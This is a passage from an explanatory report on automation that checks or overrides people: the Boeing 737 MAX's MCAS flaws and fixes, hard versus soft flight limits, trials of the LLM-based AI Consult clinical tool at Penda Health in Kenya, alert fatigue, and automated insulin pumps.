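KNKT offers a good reason why the crew did not recognise a runaway stabilizer. In a typical runaway, the stabilizer keeps moving, but MCAS moved it for a few seconds and stopped. The trim switches worked normally, and the stabilizer stayed still for five seconds after the pilot released them. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning.

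Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would have done, but without simulating a false sensor reading, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The test pilots therefore did not face the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the bad sensor also set off on the real flights. The airline crews had to diagnose several problems at once, with no indication that these had a common cause. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected the pilot to trim each one out.

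The "major" rating then determined how reliable the equipment had to be. A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one, the next level up, only once in 10 million. KNKT estimated from the MAX's short service history that a sensor failed about once in a million hours. At that rate, a single sensor met the limit for a major failure but failed ten times too often for a hazardous one. The estimate is rough because it depends on one failure. Boeing's longer record for all 737s gives a rate of about one in 10 million, which is right at the stricter limit. That record includes 25 stick-shaker activations in more than 240 million flight hours, most of them due to this type of sensor.

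In the earlier risk formula, needless interventions (*f*) were very rare, but the chance that one would do harm (*h*) was very high. The accident reports describe three flights on which a false reading repeatedly activated MCAS, and two of them crashed. The benefit of MCAS was small, since Boeing did not expect airline crews to encounter it in normal operation.

### The design faults and their repairs

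The US grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and allowed it back into service on 18 November 2020. The FAA (2020) published a review that day listing what had gone wrong and what Boeing had to change. KNKT adds some details.

| Fault | Required change |
|---|---|
| MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor | The software compares both sensors, and MCAS stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more |
| It activated again after each use of the pilots' trim switches | It can activate once, and not again until the measured angle has returned to a low value |
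| Repeated corrections could exceed what the elevators could counter | It stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft |
| Pilots did not know about it | Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots receive new training |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most aircraft | The alert is standard on every MAX |

The MAX always had two angle-of-attack sensors. The original MCAS ran in one of the two flight computers, alternating between them from flight to flight, and each computer used only the sensor on its own side. Comparing the sensors would have shown a difference of 21 degrees on the Lion Air jet and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian jet. The repaired MCAS stays off when the sensors disagree, putting "do no harm" first as Auto GCAS does.

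The pilots also could not see that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant an alert for this to be standard, but the software it received showed the alert only if an airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% had. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, for use at high speed. Flight tests then showed that MCAS was also needed near a stall at low speed, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. This meant that MCAS could push the stabilizer from neutral to fully nose-down in two uncorrected activations instead of seven.

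Boeing did not update the stabilizer safety assessment to reflect the change. It told the FAA's flight-test staff about the change, but KNKT found that the agency's flight-control specialists may not have known. The investigators also differ on whether Boeing retested the danger of an unwanted stabilizer movement. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated it in a simulator after the change and kept the same rating, while KNKT found that no simulator test had included an unwanted movement of the full 2.5 degrees.

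Limiting MCAS to one activation would not have been enough, because after the first activation on the Ethiopian flight the captain was already pulling harder than the 75-pound limit. The repeated activations and the size of the correction therefore needed separate fixes.

Boeing's reasons for not telling pilots about MCAS were that it needed no input from them, they were unlikely to encounter it, and, in Boeing's view, the existing runaway procedure covered any failure. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low speeds. In discussions that began that month, it proposed leaving MCAS out of the manual and the list of differences from the older 737, and the FAA agreed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*, a House committee investigation found a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, pressure over costs and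 schedule, and too little FAA oversight of work the agency had delegated to the company.

Whatever the motive, the omission undercut the safety analysis, which relied on quick action from pilots who had not been told about MCAS. KNKT thinks that knowing about it would have improved the Lion Air crew's chances. Between the two crashes, this knowledge was the fleet's main protection, but the Ethiopian crash suggests that it was a weak protection on its own.

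Throughout its review, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure. This may be the most important change. Boeing also added a monitor that compares the two computers' trim commands and shuts off erroneous ones. However, with only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't identify which sensor is wrong, so MCAS has to switch off. The pilot then flies an aircraft that handles slightly worse near a stall, which is much less dangerous than MCAS acting on a faulty sensor reading.

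### Who should have the last word

The MAX accidents revived an old dispute between Airbus and Boeing. Since the A320 of 1988, Airbus has built hard limits into its fly-by-wire aircraft. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, banking it beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, have soft limits. The controls get heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

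The argument for hard limits is that a frightened pilot is bad at judging how close the aircraft is to its limits. An Airbus pilot trying to avoid the ground can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce, without having to judge how close a stall is. This helped in January 2009, when US Airways flight 1549, an A320, lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The NTSB found that the protections had allowed the captain to pull fully back at very low speed without risking a stall. It also found that the software had softened his nose-up commands in the last seconds, so the aircraft hit the water with its nose a little lower than he was commanding.

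Supporters of soft limits reply that designers can't foresee every emergency, and that an aircraft is stronger than its official limits. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific after an engine lost power. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the limit a modern Airbus would impose, and landed in San Francisco with a damaged tail. A gentler pull-out would have used more height, and they had less than 10,000 feet left. However, the flight controls of an Airbus in normal operation would probably have prevented the roll.

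A stronger objection to hard limits is that they depend on accurate measurements. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in position as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers accepted the two that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. They treated a normal climb as an approaching stall and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. The crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back. They later switched off part of the air-data system, which made the computers drop the protection, and landed safely in Munich. Comparing sensors, the main repair to the MAX, would not have caught this failure because the two faulty sensors agreed.

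MCAS fits neither tradition well. Pilots formally had final authority, because they could reverse any correction and disconnect the trim motor. But Boeing had removed the override that pilots reach for first, so pulling on the column no longer stopped the nose-down trim, and the trim switches stopped MCAS for only five seconds. To stop it permanently, pilots had to use a separate pair of switches, which they had to connect with a fault they had never heard of. Boeing says pilots can now always overcome the revised MCAS with the control column, which returns final authority to them, as in Boeing's own tradition.

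How well an override works therefore matters at least as much as whether one exists. The Lufthansa crew nominally had less authority than the Lion Air crew, but they had height, a stick that could still counter the descent, and time to find out what to switch off. Hard limits are the better choice while the measurements are reliable, because pilots stall working aircraft more often than they need to pull 5 g. The limits should be lifted when the measurements are in doubt, and Airbus's computers do lift them if they detect the problem.

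Removing automatic protections can also be dangerous. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the stall protection was lost, and the crew pulled the aircraft into a stall that killed all 228 people on board. The NTSB compares the messages those pilots faced with the ones in the two MAX cockpits. In each case the crew received a string of alerts, none of which led them to the cause or the right procedure. The Air France pilots were used to an aircraft that couldn't stall, and the only warning that this had changed was one more message on a crowded screen.

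## AI that checks clinicians' decisions: the Penda Health studies in Kenya

AI Consult, a program used at a chain of clinics in Kenya, checks clinicians' notes and can only warn them; the clinician decides what to do. This makes it an advisory form of machine monitoring, unlike MCAS, which could move an aircraft's stabilizer whether or not the pilots agreed.

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, with more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Clinical officers, who have completed three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients, often without a doctor to consult. In 2025 a study by Penda and OpenAI found that officers with AI Consult, which checks their decisions, made fewer errors. A randomised trial published in 2026 found better notes but no clear improvement in patients' health.

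### What the program reads and when it runs

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the checks work. When a clinician leaves any of five fields in the electronic record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications), the system sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model's written instructions describe Penda's circumstances, summarise clinical guidelines and give examples of what should trigger each level of alert. The model responds in under three seconds on average, with a colour showing the level of alert, a reason and a suggested action.

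A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell can be opened or ignored. A red pop-up marks a safety-critical problem, and the clinician must read and acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision, which triggers a new check, or keep it.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* gives an example from Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The alert depended on the heart rate being in the record, because the program's only information about a patient is what staff type.

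### Why it warns and does not act

Auto GCAS takes control because a pilot seconds from the ground may be unconscious. A clinician usually has minutes to reconsider and can examine the patient again, which the software can't do. Leaving the decision to the clinician should also keep *h* low in the earlier risk formula, because a needless warning does harm mainly if the clinician follows it. But it also lowers *d*, because a correct warning prevents nothing if the clinician ignores it.

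More forceful alerts can cause new problems. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviews a trial of an alert that nearly blocked doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. The alert delayed the antibiotic for some patients who needed it and led doctors to inadvertently stop warfarin for others. The researchers ended the trial early, although these mistakes did not lead to worse outcomes.

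But clinicians don't reliably filter out bad advice either. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda's clinicians still had to request each check. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the revised notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version. By these counts, the tool removed more risks than it added, but the counts don't show whether the risks it removed were as serious as the ones it added.

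Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 of that version's outputs and found none unsafe. If the true rate of harmful advice were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 outputs would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards or saw different kinds of visit.

### The 2025 study

Penda gave the automatic version to half its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The analysis covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The software also ran for the second group but hid its alerts, so researchers could see what it would have flagged. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

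A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions.

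| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Approximate error rate without the tool | Approximate error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22–41%) | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% (1–19%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | 57% | 49% |

Even with AI Consult, the raters found a treatment error in about half the visits. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement makes the error rates less reliable, but it is unlikely to have produced the difference between the groups, because the raters were blinded.

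In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up answer.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) provides the better evidence on patients' health. The trial ran in all 16 clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Its main analysis included 9,347 patients.

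Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the outcomes without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. NPR reported a 23% decrease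 in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, but didn't mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

The same physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and preferred those written with AI Consult. The odds that they would rate those notes as appropriate were 74% higher for diagnoses and 71% higher for treatment plans. However, the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use, malaria prescriptions, or the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system.

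### Fewer rated errors and better health

The two studies are compatible. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whether or not their treatment was ideal. Suppose that the trial had the same 57% rate of treatment errors as the first study, that every treatment failure came from one of these errors, and that all the errors were equally likely to cause a failure. With a failure rate of 2%, about 1 error in 28 would lead to a failure, so preventing 7 errors per 100 visits would prevent only 2 or 3 failures per 1,000 visits.

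The trial couldn't have detected an effect that small. Its designers had planned it to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 patients to 10. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures to 1 more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

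Another, less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Raters who see only the notes can't tell whether a clinician examined a patient more thoroughly or just wrote more down. In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. The reduction in treatment errors was also larger when rated by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, than when rated by the physicians (22% compared with 13%). Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may be because a language model had also guided the clinicians' writing.

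Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this possibility with a different tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have less training than doctors, examined 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic also examined and treated each patient, and later compared the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia.

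The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The revised plans dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added tests for urinary infections and anaemia that were negative, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

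The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and did only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. This is strong evidence against relying on ratings of notes alone. It doesn't show that AI Consult has the same weakness, because the staff, the tool and the patients were different, and the health workers knew that their plans wouldn't affect anyone's treatment.

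Patients' own reports have a different problem, which is that some patients apparently wanted prescriptions they didn't need. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who had received inappropriate ones. A tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could therefore make some patients less satisfied.

### Getting clinicians to respond

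The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, during which use rose from 4% to 47%. The paper warned that overconfident clinicians may not ask for help, and recommended looking for alternatives to on-request checks.

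Penda first tried running the automatic checks when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Penda solved this by running the checks after each field. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert because a clinician can't make a sound diagnosis without them. Incomplete patient histories initially triggered too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed that threshold.

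Many clinicians left serious alerts unresolved in the first month. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. It started at 35–40% in both groups, although only the AI group could see the alerts. The tool's slow responses were part of the cause, and engineers fixed them. Penda then sent each clinician their own rate and their ranking among colleagues, appointed experienced users as coaches, and praised those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

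The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, which suggests that the rollout mattered as much as the software. A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the notes without changing the care, so a measure that ranks clinicians by their alerts may reward editing notes rather than improving care. The colours did bear some relation to treatment errors. Physicians found these errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green, so even green is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. For tests, the colours had no clear relation to errors.

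The later trial added no incentives or enforcement. Its panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision was justified in only 28.4%. The trial might have found a larger effect with stronger coaching.

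### Alert fatigue and the arithmetic of false alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many irrelevant ones. It differs from complacency, which comes from a machine that usually works. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, cites a study in which primary-care clinicians in the Veterans Affairs system received more than 100 alerts a day.

Conventional prescribing software checks each order against fixed rules about allergies, doses and drug combinations, and shows an alert when an order breaks one. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians dismissed 46% to 96% of these alerts. At one large hospital in Alabama, clinicians dismissed 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023, and 98.5% of the alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially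 life-threatening (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

Many of these dismissals were probably right. Only 9.7% of the alerts in Alabama concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70% the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. But clinicians who dismiss alerts by habit may also dismiss the few that matter.

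Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alerts when errors are rare. In a hypothetical example, a program catches 95% of dangerous prescriptions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 1 prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 prescriptions include 100 dangerous ones, and the program catches 95. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alerts, about 1 in 54, are correct.

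| Share of prescriptions that are dangerous | Correct alerts per 100,000 | False alerts per 100,000 | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

If clinicians dismissed 98.9% of the alerts in the first row without reading them, the program's 95 correct alerts would prevent about one error. Few alerts prevent harm in real systems, too. Pharmaceutical Press describes a US analysis of 279,476 alerts, which probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects, about one for every 700 alerts.

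AI Consult has an advantage because the raters found errors in many of Penda's visits, which puts it nearer the bottom of the table. That advantage would be smaller if clinicians improved, or in a hospital where serious mistakes are rarer. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that they are seldom wrong, which is much better than most prescribing software achieves.

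Conventional alerts can still be useful even when clinicians dismiss many of them. Bell and colleagues found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing. Only 11 measured what happened to patients, though, and 7 of those found a benefit. Most of the studies didn't meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

### Learning or dependence

Clinicians with AI Consult gradually set off fewer serious (red) alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but stayed at 45–50% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, because the first check comes before any advice on that part of the visit. Clinicians probably learned both better medicine and what the program checks for in the notes, since some red alerts are about missing information.

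Learning and dependence can also occur together. A clinician might remember to record vital signs but stop checking drug doses because the software will do it. A study could test for this by taking the tool away and measuring whether performance falls below its original level, but neither Penda study did so. Budzyń and colleagues came closer to such a test in a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland. After clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the drop.

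AI Consult has one protection against lost skill, because it comments on a finding or decision only after the clinician has written it down. Colonoscopy software, by contrast, highlights growths while the doctor is still looking for them. Even so, Penda as an organisation may already depend on the tool. Robert Korom, one of its leaders, told TIME that the results had changed the standard of care Penda expects and that Penda probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be completely without the tool.

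### Who ran the studies and who is responsible

OpenAI funded the 2025 study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda, and both organisations stood to gain from a good result. Blinding the raters reduced the scope for bias, but the later trial addresses this concern better. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. Two of its authors held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, so the trial wasn't completely independent of the companies. But it reported a null result on its main outcome, which neither company would have wanted.

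In the trial, clinicians remained fully responsible for their patients, and Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. A clinician who follows harmful advice is therefore responsible for it, and one who dismisses a correct red alert may leave a record that they acknowledged the warning. Elish's concern that operators absorb the blame for a system's failures applies here, especially when a clinician sees five or six patients an hour.

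The argument for this arrangement is that only the clinician has examined the patient and can refuse the advice. That is a good reason to hold clinicians responsible for their decisions, but not for faults they can't see. In the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. The pop-ups did not yet appear reliably, and Penda could not determine whether the clinician had seen them.

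## Insulin pumps that share control with the patient

Unlike AI Consult, which can warn a clinician but can't treat anyone, an automated insulin pump gives a potentially dangerous drug by itself, day and night, often while the patient is asleep. The patient can also give the pump instructions, and at mealtimes it usually works best when they do.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood. Too little insulin raises blood glucose and can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal buildup of acids in the blood. Too much can lower glucose until the person becomes confused or passes out (severe hypoglycaemia), which can also be fatal.

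A hybrid closed-loop system uses a control program to link a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) describe how the program reads the sensor, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and works out how much insulin would keep it in range. In the system they studied, the pump then gives a small dose every five minutes. The patient adds a larger dose, called a bolus, for each meal. According to HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026), current systems also rely on users to announce exercise and even sleep.

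An insulin pump that shares control with the patient closely fits the 2013 definition of a hybrid, because it monitors a person and acts by itself while also taking that person's commands. If the patient does nothing for an hour, the pump keeps dosing. The patient can also choose the target glucose level. In CamAPS FX, a widely used control app, the default target is 104 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre), and the user can set it anywhere from 80 to 200, according to the review *Closed-loop therapy*.

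### One lunch, with and without an announcement

The patient and the pump share control because insulin acts slowly. Fast-acting insulin injected under the skin takes roughly 15 minutes to start working, has its strongest effect an hour or more later and lasts for several hours. A sandwich can raise glucose sooner than that. The sensor adds a further delay of several minutes because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells instead of in the blood. A pump that waits for glucose to rise therefore starts late, and it can't remove insulin it has already given. The patient knows about a meal before the sensor can detect its effect.

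The table uses illustrative numbers for an invented patient who eats 60 grams of carbohydrate at 12:30. One unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, and her normal background supply is 0.8 units an hour. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL, or 3.9 to 10 millimoles per litre, the unit used in Britain.

| Time | Glucose, lunch announced | Pump's response | Glucose, lunch not announced | Pump's response |
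|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | 120 | Gives the 6 units she confirms | 120 | Continues at 0.8 units an hour |
| 13:00 | 145 | Continues at 0.8 units an hour | 155 | Predicts 200, raises background to 2 units an hour |
| 13:30 | 170 | Predicts 178, raises background to 1 unit an hour | 205 | Adds a 1-unit correction |
| 14:30 | 150 | Predicts 125, returns to 0.8 units an hour | 245 | Adds another 1-unit correction |
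| 15:30 | 110 | Predicts 85, cuts background to 0.3 units an hour | 210 | Continues at 2 units an hour |
| 16:30 | 105 | Returns to 0.8 units an hour | 150 | Predicts 105, stops background insulin |

When she announces lunch, the pump makes only small adjustments to correct for errors in her carbohydrate count. When she doesn't, it gives about 6 extra units by 16:30, almost as much as the dose for an announced lunch. But her glucose has spent nearly three hours above the range, and some of the late insulin is still working after her body has absorbed most of the food. A more aggressive program would shorten the high but increase the risk of a low afterwards.

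### Trials of hybrid pumps

The main early trial compared Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ system with a pump and sensor that had no automation. Brown, Kovatchev, Beck and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven US centres, 112 of them to the automated system, and followed them for six months. Everyone completed the trial.

Time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points equals about 2.6 hours a day. People with the automated system also spent 13 fewer minutes a day with low blood sugar (below 70 mg/dL).

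The advantage was largest at about 5 a.m., when the typical patient was in range 89% of the time with automation and 62% without it. Patients are not usually eating then, so they have little information to add. Brown and colleagues attribute the pattern to the program's design, which aims for lower glucose late in the night.

Neither group had a case of severe hypoglycaemia, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the system prevents it. Six people in the automated group had a severe low in the year before the trial, so about three would be expected in six months, few enough that there could have been none by chance. The control group also had none, even though its pumps lacked the now common feature that suspends insulin when the software predicts a low. The participants were also unusually experienced, since 79% already used a pump.

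Later evidence shows similar levels of control. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, a 2025 review of 37 randomised trials, found an average time in range of 71% in studies of adults and 64% in studies of people under 18. In *Real-world evidence on the CamAPS FX hybrid closed-loop system*, Boughton reported a median of 69.6% among 35,714 users in 2024, which leaves a typical user out of range for about seven hours a day. That analysis excluded people who had the automation on less than 30% of the time, so it may slightly overstate the system's performance.

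### Systems that patients built

Patients and their families had automated pumps years before companies sold them. Under the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting, they connected ordinary pumps and sensors to small computers, and later to phones, and published the code. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of one such program, OpenAPS, then developed ways to handle unannounced meals. The program gives small extra doses as soon as glucose rises unexpectedly and cuts background insulin to compensate, so more of the insulin starts working early.

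Users can also adjust far more settings than on a commercial pump. This helps people whom the standard settings don't suit, but it lets them make the program more aggressive than is safe. Lal and colleagues say that the person setting it up should ideally have expertise in diabetes, the algorithm and human-machine interaction, and that few specialists have all three.

In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned patients against unauthorised systems after one gave a patient an insulin overdose in response to repeated false high readings. It later cleared Tidepool Loop, a program that grew out of the same community, for use with compatible pumps and sensors. Lal and colleagues, one of whom works with OpenAPS, treat the clearance as evidence that open-source methods are rigorous. They also cite a randomised trial of the OpenAPS algorithm and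 an international consensus statement that judged these systems safe and effective. The clearance applies only to one version that an organisation is responsible for, not to other versions that patients install at home.

### Removing the meal announcement

Counting carbohydrates several times a day for life is tiring. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, notes that people often misjudge the amount or don't enter it. Developers have therefore tried to build systems that work without carbohydrate counts. They usually call these systems "fully closed-loop", although Lal and colleagues point out that some researchers reserve that term for systems that need no user input at all.

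The most useful trial is CLOSE IT, because it isolated the effect of announcing meals to the system. *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) describes how 73 adults used the same open-source system for 12 weeks, after which half of them were randomly assigned to stop announcing meals. Diabeloop (2026), a French company, reports a trial of its own software in adolescents. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* describes the third study below, FCL@Home, which tested a different system for 12 days, including five under supervision.

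| Study | Participants | Comparison | Change in time in range without announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSE IT | 73 adults | Same system with announcements | 2.2 points lower |
| Diabeloop's trial | 49 adolescents | Same software with all meals announced | 5.9 points lower |
| Diabeloop's trial | 49 adolescents | Their usual treatment | Almost 14 points higher |
| FCL@Home | Ages 14 to 60 | Their usual care, automated or not | 6 points higher |

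Full automation controls glucose slightly less well than a system in which the patient announces every meal. The confidence interval in CLOSE IT ran from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better, so full automation could reduce time in range by as much as an hour and a half a day, or not at all. Compared with ordinary care, it can be a large improvement, particularly for people who are struggling. In FCL@Home, participants whose long-term glucose was high at the start gained about 13 points.

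Intermediate designs may keep much of the benefit with less work for the patient. Lal and colleagues describe a trial in which 32 adults entered every meal as 50 grams of carbohydrate and took a fixed dose with it. Their glucose was in range 79% of the time, compared with 73% on conventional treatment without automation. The trial didn't compare this method with exact carbohydrate counting, but it suggests that telling the pump about a meal helps even when the size is a rough guess.

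Patients in some trials also valued the freedom. In *CamAPS Liberty*, an explainer from the charity Breakthrough T1D, Hillis (2026) says participants in the CLEAR trial reported better sleep and mood and were sad to go back to counting carbohydrates. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* reports that the trial's 26 adults used a fully closed-loop system for eight weeks and their usual pump with a glucose sensor for another eight. Responses in FCL@Home were more mixed, with some participants reporting less control and flexibility and a lower quality of life.

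Exercise remains a problem because it can lower glucose quickly, and a pump that delivers only insulin can't add sugar. The pump can stop the background supply, but earlier doses keep working, so a warning before exercise is useful for the same reason as one before lunch. In FCL@Home, lows interrupted 16 of 82 supervised exercise sessions, although glucose never fell below 54 mg/dL. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, presents a new consensus framework of requirements for fully closed-loop systems, including a 30-minute exercise test. HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) reports that only the highest tier has to pass the test because it is "somewhat aspirational".

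Companies have begun to sell systems that can run without meal announcements. Diabeloop made the announcements optional in some versions of its European software in early 2025, and the FDA cleared its newer system, DBLG2, with the same option in December 2025. CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced approval of a fully closed-loop feature, which mylife Diabetes Care (2026) launched in March as CamAPS Liberty. Hillis notes that nobody has studied CamAPS Liberty in pregnancy or in children under 13. Users can leave it on permanently or turn it on for a difficult week. Diabeloop's European users skipped all meal announcements on only about 9% of days, so most seem to treat the option as an occasional break.

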